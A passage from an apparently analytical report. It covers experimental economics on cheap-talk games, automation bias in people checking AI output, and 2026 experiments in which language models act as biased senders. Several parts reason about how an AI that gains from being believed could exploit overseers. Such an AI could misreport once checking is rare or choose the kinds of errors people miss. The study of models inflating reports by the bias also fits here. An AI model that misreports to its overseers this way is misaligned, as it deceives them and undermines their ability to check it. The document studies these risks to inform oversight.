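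Over all 580 rounds at this bias, the average state was 4.95, the average message 7.18 and the average action 5.59. Senders thus overstated the truth by about 2.2. Receivers took off 1.6 of this and let 0.6 through. Both predictions of the standard model, no deception on average and no gain from inflating, therefore fail here. (With an exponent of 1.4 the best action is not exactly the average state, but Cai and Wang's calculated best responses would average about 4.8, which is lower still.)

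A receiver who chose 5 every time without reading the message would have earned 71.6 points, so these receivers would have done better to ignore the messages, even though the messages contained information. The loss depends on the stakes. In two further sessions, where the penalty for a distant action grew more slowly, receivers earned about as much as they would have by ignoring the messages. Overcommunication persisted in both sessions. In one of them, the sender's own information had a one in ten chance of being a random draw, and receivers trusted the messages about as much as before. Cai and Wang take this as evidence against the idea that people simply defer to an expert who knows the answer.

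Experience did not help much. In one session the bias stayed at 4 for 31 rounds, and neither payoffs nor correlations moved clearly towards the equilibrium. Receivers earned 67.8 points per round in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle in which receivers did become less gullible. Those players had 60 rounds, met each opponent about ten times and saw a summary of everyone's play after each round. An overseer who sees only her own cases, one at a time, has much less to learn from.

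Senders can learn too. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives reported to one receiver and exaggerated more over time.

The numeric messages used in laboratory games don't closely resemble a coding agent's report, but *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* found that overcommunication and exaggeration persist when senders write free text. Free text also made outcomes more efficient and benefited senders more than receivers.

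### Reasoning a step or two ahead

Cai and Wang test two explanations for overcommunication, limited depth of reasoning and noisy choice, without ranking one above the other. In level-k models, which are based on limited depth of reasoning, people start from a simple rule and take a fixed number of steps away from it. Following Vincent Crawford, Cai and Wang start from literal language, so a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the message. A level-1 sender does what works best against a level-0 receiver, and a level-1 receiver does what works best against a level-1 sender. In the same way, a level-2 sender responds to a level-1 receiver, and a level-2 receiver responds to a level-2 sender.

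They sorted the 32 players in the long session by the rule each followed in more than 60 percent of rounds, allowing errors of one. They also calculated what each rule would have earned against the messages and actions people chose.

| Type | Sender's rule | Senders | Points | Receiver's rule | Receivers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | tell the truth | 2 | 22.8 | believe the message | 3 | 58.2 |
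| Level 1 | add 4, up to 9 | 8 | 46.1 | undo the added 4 | 3 | 71.9 |
| Level 2 | always say 9 | 10 | 48.7 | always choose 5 | 11 | 71.6 |
| Sophisticated | say 7 if the state is 1, otherwise 9 | 4 | 50.3 | best response to actual messages | 9 | 76.6 |
| Unclassified | | 8 | | | 6 | |

Senders who told the truth earned less than half of what the best rule earned. Believing the message was the worst of the receivers' rules.

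Only three of 32 receivers were fully credulous. If everyone else had been right on average, those three would have accounted for only about 0.2 of the 0.6 points of exaggeration that got through. The rest must come from receivers who discounted the messages, but not enough. A level-1 receiver, for example, assumes that a 9 comes from a sender whose state is 5, 7 or 9, and answers 7. But level-2 senders say 9 in every state, so the average state behind a 9 was only about 6, and her answer is about one point too high.

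The model may also explain why average payoffs looked normal. Believers do better than in equilibrium when paired with truth-tellers and worse when paired with liars. With random pairing, these gains and losses largely cancel.

Cai and Wang simulated this mix of types. When they assumed that the unclassified players were truthful or trusting half the time and random otherwise, the simulated correlations were 0.39, 0.52 and 0.22, close to the session's actual 0.38, 0.53 and 0.18. But when they assumed that these players alternated between levels 0 and 1, the model predicted too much communication. The higher levels are also hard to tell apart, because a level-2 receiver behaves exactly like one who has worked out the equilibrium. Cai and Wang therefore call these results inconclusive.

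Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) tracked senders' eye movements in a similar game to study their reasoning. Where senders looked on the payoff table fitted the level-k account. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the game with Taiwanese players, using the original five-state version and a three-state one. They again found overcommunication and could sort players into levels.

### Noise, cursedness and conscience

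Limited reasoning has three main rivals, and they make different predictions about receivers.

Cai and Wang also test quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people have correct beliefs about one another but choose noisily, like the Boltzmann-rational overseer of the flags example. Fitting the model to the long session gave correlations of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.18, and Cai and Wang judge that it explains the pattern of communication well. But it predicts 23.5 points for senders, who actually earned 37.4, so it misses most of what they gained from exaggerating. This is because receivers with correct beliefs would scatter their actions around the right ones, and random choices would pull the average towards 5. Noise gives no obvious reason for an average of 5.59. The model also cannot explain why people used "9" for high states and not for low ones, since it would work just as well with the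 labels swapped.

Cursed equilibrium, an idea of Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, keeps choices precise and distorts beliefs. A cursed receiver knows how often each message occurs but underrates how much it depends on what the sender knows. If χ is her degree of cursedness, from 0 to 1, then with squared losses her action is

χ · 5 + (1 − χ) · (average state behind the message)

where 5 is the average state before any message. This sounds like a theory of gullibility, but it makes her respond too little. In Cai and Wang's data, the average actions after 3, 5 and 7 do lie between the average state and 5, as the formula requires. After a 9 they do not. The average state was 5.96, so every value of χ gives an action between 5 and 5.96, and receivers chose 6.61. Since 9 made up more than half of all messages, cursedness misses the main case of over-belief.

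Senders may dislike saying false things, or dislike what a lie does to the other player, and early experiments by Uri Gneezy found signs of both. Such aversion to lying would make messages informative, so receivers would be right to give them some weight, but it does not explain why receivers gave them more weight than was justified.

### Honest senders or credulous receivers?

In the long session, a receiver would have earned 71.6 points by ignoring every message and 76.6 by decoding them perfectly, so the senders' excess honesty, whatever its source, was worth roughly 5 points to a receiver. Receivers actually earned 65.7, about 6 points less than if they had ignored every message, partly because they were careless and partly because they believed too much.

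In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed a game that separates honesty from calculation to find out why senders are so truthful. The sender sees either blue or green. The receiver can bet on blue, bet on green or play safe, and earns 80 for a correct bet, 10 for a wrong one and 50 for playing safe. A sender who sees blue earns the same as the receiver. A sender who sees green earns 30 if the receiver bets on blue, 10 if she bets on green and 50 if she plays safe, so he would rather she believe the colour is blue than know it is green. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver always plays safe.

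Three features of the experiment bear on motives:

- The same people also reported a private observation to the experimenter, with no other player involved. Those who were truthful there were not reliably truthful in the games.
- Players knew whether a round counted towards their opponent's pay. It made no difference to how they communicated, so kindness towards the opponent played little part.
- Players worked in teams of two and had to put their views on how to play to their partner, which revealed what they expected of the other side. Most truthful senders were doing what paid best given those expectations.

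A sender who sees blue and expects to be believed tells the truth for profit. Players' expectations were often wrong. Few senders expected equilibrium play, and at most half of the receivers did. Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking explains most overcommunication, and they cite Wood's estimate, which also gives limited rationality more weight than honesty. Because talking to a partner might encourage calculation, they also ran a version without teams. The findings on honesty and kindness held, but the evidence on expectations comes only from the teams.

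In *Why Lying Pays* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2005), the sender was type A or type B and announced one or the other. Both types wanted the receiver to believe they were type A. Type B senders lied in 54 of 78 rounds, so an announcement of "A" was true only 54 percent of the time. At those odds, acting on the announcement was worth about 2.6 points on average and a safe action was worth 3, but a third of receivers still acted on the announcement.

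Kawagoe and Takizawa had players take both roles, and found that most believers were not honest people who expected others to be like them. Of 13 players with individual records, only one was both a truth-teller and a believer, while four hid their type as senders but still tended to believe as receivers. Similarly, a player in Cai and Wang's long session nearly always sent 9 but usually took other people's messages at face value.

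People in these games do not always believe too much. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites work by Li and Peeters in which receivers gave messages too little weight, out of risk aversion or general distrust. To explain why some receivers are credulous, Blume, Lai and Lim suggest that they may have learned what words mean in ordinary situations, where listeners usually benefit from taking words literally.

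The dispute over senders' motives matters less for an AI sender with no aversion to lying. Conscience and shallow reasoning both make human messages more informative than theory predicts, but a system trained to maximise its score need not have either. How well this describes language models is an empirical question. Even with such a sender, receivers would still have the same habits. Suppose the system had played Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, using the most profitable rule from the long session, and receivers had reacted to each message as they did to human senders. The average action would have been about 6.2 when the average state was 5, an excess about twice what human senders achieved.

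That calculation assumes that receivers would treat an AI's messages like a person's. They might be warier of a machine, or less wary.

### When the interested sender is an AI

The closest test is *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), an online experiment with 3,700 participants. Investors first decided how much of 100 units to put into an index fund each period, then chose between two providers. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, the other 6 units and 3 percent. The better choice depended only on the amount invested. With 50 units, the first provider leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, before any growth. With 100 units, the second is better. Comparing the two takes only two multiplications, yet without advice only 64 percent chose correctly.

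Some investors could chat with an adviser that had orders, or a financial incentive, to promote a provider picked at random. In one group the adviser was a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, and investors weren't told of any interest behind its advice. In a second group the same chatbot was presented as coming from the investor's "bank", and investors knew that the participant playing the bank earned a bonus that depended on their choice. A third group chatted with a human participant who earned such a bonus, and a smaller fourth group with people who said they worked as financial advisers. Investors never learned which choice triggered the bonus. The last column, calculated from the two middle ones, gives the average if each kind of provider is promoted equally often.

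| Adviser | Correct choices when it promotes the better fund | When it promotes the worse fund | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87% | 34% | 53 points | 61% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% | 55 points | 63% |
| Human, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% | 31 points | 64% |
| Professional, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% | 44 points | 60% |

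A difference of zero would mean that an investor ignored her adviser. Investors followed a chatbot with a stake in their choice much more than they followed a human with one. The gap between the chatbot and lay advisers is statistically clear. The gap between the chatbot and professionals is smaller, and it is uncertain because only 200 investors received professional advice. No form of advice improved choices on average, because the gains when it pointed to the better fund were offset by the losses when it pointed to the worse one.

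Disclosing a conflict of interest also did not make people discount the chatbot's advice. Greubel and colleagues had expected it to, but the two chatbot groups behaved almost identically. No group received human advice without a disclosed conflict, so the experiment cannot show how much disclosure made investors discount human advice, or whether people forgive a conflict of interest more readily in an AI than in a person.

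The chatbot may have argued better. When Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate each conversation for persuasiveness, the AI's advice averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' 4.7. Controlling for these ratings reduced the overall AI advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, although 6.3 points remained when they also controlled for features of the language. The rater was GPT-5 mini, the model that had written the AI's advice, and it may rate its own style more highly. Even so, the result suggests that people were persuaded by the argument rather than by a special faith in machines.

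Other experiments also show little sign of such faith. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. They preferred a chatbot's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. Neither adviser had a conflict of interest. People show less trust, fairness and cooperation when they know that an AI is making their partner's decisions, according to *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), a report on a study in *PNAS Nexus*. People seem to be more guarded when an AI acts for an opponent than when it advises them.

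### What people need to know before they discount

Investors who knew only that somebody had an interest could not correct for it, because they did not know its direction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a disclosure that included the direction. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. With no disclosure, the chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying that they were dealing with an AI did not change this effect, which is unsurprising because at least 98 percent of every group already knew. The effect fell to 6.3 points among participants who read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose.

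Even full knowledge of the chatbot's aim removed only half of the chatbot's influence. This result is an imperfect measure of credulity because the chatbot used facts and evidence, and a rational listener may learn something from an advocate. The study also had no human advocate for comparison.

People who know the direction of an adviser's bias do not always discount its advice enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2 percent chose a promoted book. Among participants who were warned and saw a "Sponsored" label on every promoted book, the share was 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These participants may not have registered the warning, since they too did poorly when asked afterwards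 which books the chatbot had favoured. They also had less reason to resist than people offered a fund that is certain to pay less, because a sponsored book may still suit the reader's taste.

Discounting what an AI says leaves people less accurate when the AI is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 percent, so participants who read it kept more of their misconception.

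## How often do human overseers accept wrong output from AI?

In laboratory games, the sender has a motive to mislead and receivers earn money by detecting the deception, but most research on people and automation studies systems that have no stake in the outcome and are sometimes wrong by accident. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on automated output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) define in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of medical AI. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when an overseer merges a patch because the coding agent wrongly reported that it passed its tests. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an overseer misses a bug in the login code because the agent's report listed no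 problems there and she never opened it.

Rosbach and colleagues draw on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who explained both errors as failures of attention. A person with several tasks shifts her attention from a system that has been reliable to whatever seems to need it more. She may then never look at evidence that contradicts the system, or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

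On this account, an overseer can rely on a system too much without thinking highly of it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Both trust and a wish to save time make people more willing to rely on a system.

### Checking values one at a time

In the largest recent experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong and how. The results come from the last seven tables, where four values were wrong.

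Workers caught 82 percent of typing errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of values copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of values that broke a rule for what counted as a company's emissions, although the rules were on every screen. On a simple average across the four types of error, workers missed about one wrong value in three.

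Beck and colleagues also varied the conditions of the work:

- Some workers had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer values as wrong and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse.
- For half of the workers, the first three values were all wrong, and for the other half all were right. This made no difference to how they treated the next seven.
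- A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. It was only £0.75, which may have been too little.

Workers' attitudes toward AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused. Someone who doesn't understand the rules for counting emissions would probably pick the wrong value from the table even without AI. The 31 percent may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than deference to a machine.

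### Judging an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in a position closer to an AI overseer's. Participants judged answers on subjects they knew little about, and knew only that the AI was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent, below the 75 percent they would have achieved by always copying the model.

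Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. On that question, 72 participants ended up with the right answer, and in 20 of those cases the model had itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. The other 120, or about 63 percent, did not reach it. Participants did pick up some signs of error, since the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

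These results show at most mild over-reliance. If an adviser is right three times in four, its answer to a two-choice question should multiply the odds of that answer by 3, before considering any other evidence. Participants' odds rose by a factor of about 3.8, averaged over right and wrong answers, but they had also gained further evidence from talking to the model for several minutes.

In the second study, which gave people more time and better tools, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74 percent. Research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, and this also happened in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect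 confirmation bias, with people who expected the AI to be right treating every claim they could verify as further evidence that it was.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73 percent right. The comparison is rough with so few people, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answer did not lower overall accuracy. It may have changed which questions people got wrong. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators who corrected machine suggestions made more systematic errors, while those working alone made more random ones. A second reviewer can catch random errors but is less likely to catch an error that the same AI suggested to both reviewers.

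### Doctors and medical images

Medical researchers usually measure automation bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI made them more accurate overall, but 7 percent of the assessments were negative consultations. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

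It would be a mistake to conclude that experts accept only 7 percent of an AI's errors. As an earlier report on the same experiment explains, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the 7 percent is a share of all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right. It is the product of three quantities:

(share the expert first got right) × (share of those where the AI was wrong) × (share of those where the expert switched to a wrong answer)

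Suppose experts working alone were right on 70 percent of the images. If the AI was wrong on a fifth of those images, experts could have been misled in 14 percent of all assessments, so a rate of 7 percent means they were misled half of the time. If the AI was wrong on half of those images, the same 7 percent means they were misled only one time in five. The 7 percent also includes correct estimates that experts would have changed after two weeks even without AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to show how many there were.

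A time limit made the errors from negative consultations larger, but it did not make such consultations more common. Experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time, as the attention account predicts.

The result can also depend on whose labels count as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had 51 participants classify medical images before and after seeing an AI's output. By the data set's original labels, the output turned 184 wrong decisions into right ones and 59 right decisions into wrong ones, so it helped about three times as often as it harmed. On the 27 images that were unambiguous by a new standard from independent radiologists, it helped 61 times and harmed 40 times. If researchers score users against the same faulty labels the AI learned from, they count a user who adopts the AI's mistake as correct.

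### What users of coding agents approve

Users often oversee coding agents by approving or rejecting requests to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users accept wrong output, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

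Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the danger was visible in the text. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

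The decline fits the attention account well. The overall rate is harder to apply to ordinary work, because the testers used a test environment and had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The classifier has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026.

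Many users had already stopped reviewing requests one by one. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent.

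Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for problems that are visible while the agent works. Waiting for signs of trouble works less well against omission errors, because the user won't interrupt an agent whose report leaves the problem out. The trend may also partly reflect which users kept using the agent. The data cover people who joined after September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 used the agent several times a day and may have been unusually comfortable with it from the start.

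Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code won't catch them. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is probably because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, rather than because knowing about incidents makes people careless, but a survey cannot establish the cause.

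Requests can also be too obscure to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user could not tell from the request what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the paper counts only reports of harm, it does not show how often approving a request leads to harm.

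Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely people looked at a request depended on the task's importance, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

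### Weak bias, and too little reliance

Not all studies find that people defer too much. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 evaluations of AI that helps people analyse data or make decisions. Some found clear automation bias and others little or none. Results differed even among studies of experts using the same kind of system, one that makes a single recommendation for the user to accept or reject. This may be partly because experts can often decide from the raw data. A doctor who can choose a treatment from the patient's results can compare the recommendation with their own choice, unlike Recchia and colleagues' participants when they faced a question about Lojban.

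Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when they worked alone.

People can also rely on AI too little, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one form, "algorithm aversion", in which people reject accurate recommendations, for example because they have seen the system make a mistake. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21 percent of workers accepted one correct value in the tables, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

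For numerical estimates, researchers measure how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30 percent of the way from their own view toward the advice, although 50 percent would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their view. General practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 54 percent of the way.

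In the pathology experiment, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, meaning that a number pulls people's judgement towards it. But nearly equal weights are close to the rational benchmark, and the experts became more accurate. Relying on the AI this much can therefore look like a bias in the cases where the AI is wrong, even if it looks like good judgement across all cases.

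### When accepting errors is sensible

Suppose an AI is right 96 percent of the time and its errors are accidents. As in the inspection game, the overseer loses 1 when she checks a report and 20 when she accepts a wrong one. She loses 1 per report if she checks them all, but only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 on average if she checks none. She should therefore accept every report without checking, and a researcher who planted errors would find that she accepted all of them.

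If the AI were right only 94 percent of the time, the overseer should check every report. If her checks are perfect, she would go from accepting all wrong output to accepting none, even though her psychology hasn't changed. So the rate at which a sensible person accepts errors depends heavily on how common and harmful the errors are.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how likely the worker is to spot an error. If a check catches an error with probability d, it is worthwhile only when the share of wrong reports exceeds c/(dL), where c is the cost of checking and L is the cost of a missed error. With the costs above and the catch rates from the emissions experiment, the threshold is about 6 percent for typing errors and 16 percent for errors about the rules. A worker may therefore be using her time well if she doesn't look hard for errors she would probably miss.

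Permission requests are a more extreme case. If reading a request takes five seconds and a dangerous command would take ten hours to fix, reading saves time only if more than one request in 7,200 is dangerous. Many actions are easier to undo than that. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Some people who click "approve" without reading may therefore have judged the odds correctly. Others may be tired or may underestimate the risk of a rare disaster, and we can't tell from the approval rate how many people are in each group.

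All of this assumes that errors are accidents, which don't become more common when the overseer stops checking. But an AI that gains from misreporting will make more false claims once she checks too rarely to deter it, because each one then leaves it better off. An overseer may reasonably get used to accepting reports from an honest but fallible system, and the same habit can then be very harmful with a strategic one.

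### Trusting accuracy and ignoring motive

Credulity, in the sense that matters for communication games, is a failure to correct a report for the sender's motive. The difference from trust in accuracy is easiest to see if the overseer has an estimate of her own. Her final judgement can then be written as

(1 − w) × own estimate + w × (report − d)

where w is the weight she gives to the AI's information and d is the amount she subtracts for its motive. Automation bias makes w too high. Credulity means that d is zero when it should be positive.

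Suppose an agent habitually adds 0.2 when it reports what its code is worth, so it reports code worth 0.5 as 0.7. Two overseers each inspect the code and correctly value it at 0.5. Both give equal weight to their own view and the agent's, so they have the same w, but only the credulous one is deceived. It averages 0.5 and 0.7 to get 0.6, while the strategic one first subtracts 0.2 from the report and stays at 0.5.

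If the AI has no motive to slant its reports, the right value of d is zero, and credulous and strategic overseers behave identically. An experiment in which the AI errs only by accident therefore cannot show who would discount a biased report. The 50 percent benchmark for weight of advice also assumes that the adviser means well.

For the same reason, under-reliance gives little protection against a motivated AI. Suppose that all overseers take reports at face value but move only 30 percent of the way towards them, and that their own estimates are right on average. An AI with the goal of making reliance exceed quality by 0.1 can achieve it by adding 0.33 to each report, if the scale is long enough. These overseers would look too sceptical in a study of advice-taking, but the AI would mislead them as much as it would mislead overseers who adopted its reports completely.

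Beck and colleagues measured a general scepticism towards AI and automation, which led people to reject correct values as well as wrong ones. This isn't a correction for motive either. An overseer who corrects for motive would discount an agent's praise for its own work, but would have no reason to doubt the agent when it admits a fault.

### What the rates say about α

No study of automation bias measures the credulous share α, but some give an upper limit. Let s be the probability that an overseer who is not credulous nevertheless lets a false report through, because she is busy, can't see the error or has decided that checking isn't worthwhile. Then

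share of false reports accepted = α + (1 − α)s

Since s cannot be negative, α is at most the share accepted. The limit holds only for the people and the task in the study, and it assumes that people didn't reject reports at random.

| Study | Wrong output | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | value with a typing error | 18% |
| Beck and colleagues | value for the wrong year or category | about 23% |
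| Beck and colleagues | value that broke the counting rules | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | wrong answer to a two-choice question | 63% |
| Anthropic | clearly dangerous command | 86% |

The errors that are easiest to catch give the most informative upper limit on α. A worker who catches a typing error has evidently compared the value with the table, so she wasn't simply taking the AI's word for it. Therefore, α was probably no higher than about 0.18 among Beck and colleagues' workers. Many of the same workers missed errors about the counting rules, but most of them probably looked and did not understand.

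The 86 percent rate is the highest in the table, but it is the weakest evidence of credulity. The approval request showed Anthropic's testers the dangerous command in plain text, so a tester who believed every word of it would have had good reason to refuse. The experiment measured how many testers paid enough attention to the request to react. Users' responses to longer proposals support this reading, since they reject 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but the gap is hard to explain if users believe whatever the agent shows them.

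Experiments in which the sender has a motive give better evidence on α, the credulous share. In Cai and Wang's long session, where players knew the sender's bias exactly, only three of 32 receivers took messages at face value. By contrast, investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment followed a chatbot's advice just as closely when they knew that the bank behind it had an interest in their choice, although they didn't know which fund it favoured. The credulous share therefore seems to depend on how much people know about the motive, so a single number for all human overseers would be misleading.

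An AI whose only goal is approval benefits equally in the short run from any false claim that is accepted, whether the overseer believed it, skimmed it or lacked the knowledge to judge it. The overall acceptance rate, α + (1 − α)s, therefore matters more than α alone, and the table gives rough values for it. Experience can lower s, however, because an inattentive overseer who learns that the AI misreports on purpose can start checking more often. An overseer who still believes every report has no reason to check more.

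The published rates may also be too low for an AI that can choose its errors. In the emissions experiment, people missed the four planted errors about a third of the time on average. An AI that had learned which errors people miss would break the counting rules instead of making typing errors, and people would accept more than two thirds of its false values.

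## How do language models report when their payoff depends on being believed?

An AI benefits from human overseers' habits only if its reports exploit those habits. In 2026, several research groups studied how language models report by giving them the sender's role in a communication game and a payoff that depended on how the receiver reacted.

### The truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in the Crawford-Sobel game. In each call the model received the true state, a number between 0 and 1, along with the payoff rule and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. It then sent one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, another instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stated that accurate and honest communication was important. Including later extensions, the experiment used 39,569 calls.

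In equilibrium, a biased sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the state, but the models revealed nearly everything about it. Without a bias they reported the state exactly, and with one they usually reported the state plus the bias. For example, they reported "0.62" when the state was 0.5 and the bias was 0.12. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and the models still added the bias even when told that honesty mattered.

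The table shows informativeness on a scale from 0, where the report gives no information about the state, to 1, where it identifies the state to within a twentieth of the range. Llama-3.3-70B is left out because its outputs broke the format rules too often.

| Bias b | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' reports | Ratio | AI's median loss | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
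| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.0163 | 0.0144 |

The models' reporting pattern is the best reply to a fully credulous audience (α = 1 in the formula b/α). Cai and Wang's level-1 senders followed the same pattern when they added 4 to the truth.

The AI gains nothing from this habit if the overseer corrects for it. She subtracts b and learns x, and the AI loses b², as it would by reporting honestly. The receiver in this experiment made such a correction. It was a statistical program fitted to the models' own messages and the true states, which is why the last two columns nearly match.

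Adding b is also the rule an AI in the squared-loss model would choose if it could commit to any reporting rule. A model that always adds b gets the benefit of that commitment without making it, as long as strategic overseers know it does this.

The models' behavior is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the prompts did not specify whether the receiver knew the bias, b. A receiver who doesn't know b can't subtract it, so adding b may have reflected a reasonable guess that the receiver didn't know it. Second, most messages were bare numbers. "0.62" could mean "the state is 0.62", which is a misreport, or "please choose 0.62", which is an open request. A credulous overseer would act on both in the same way.

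### Models that know the equilibrium and don't use it

In a follow-up, the prompt included the fact that the equilibrium divides the range into intervals, and the number of intervals, but not the cut-offs. Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct equilibrium interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent. The other four models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, almost never named one.

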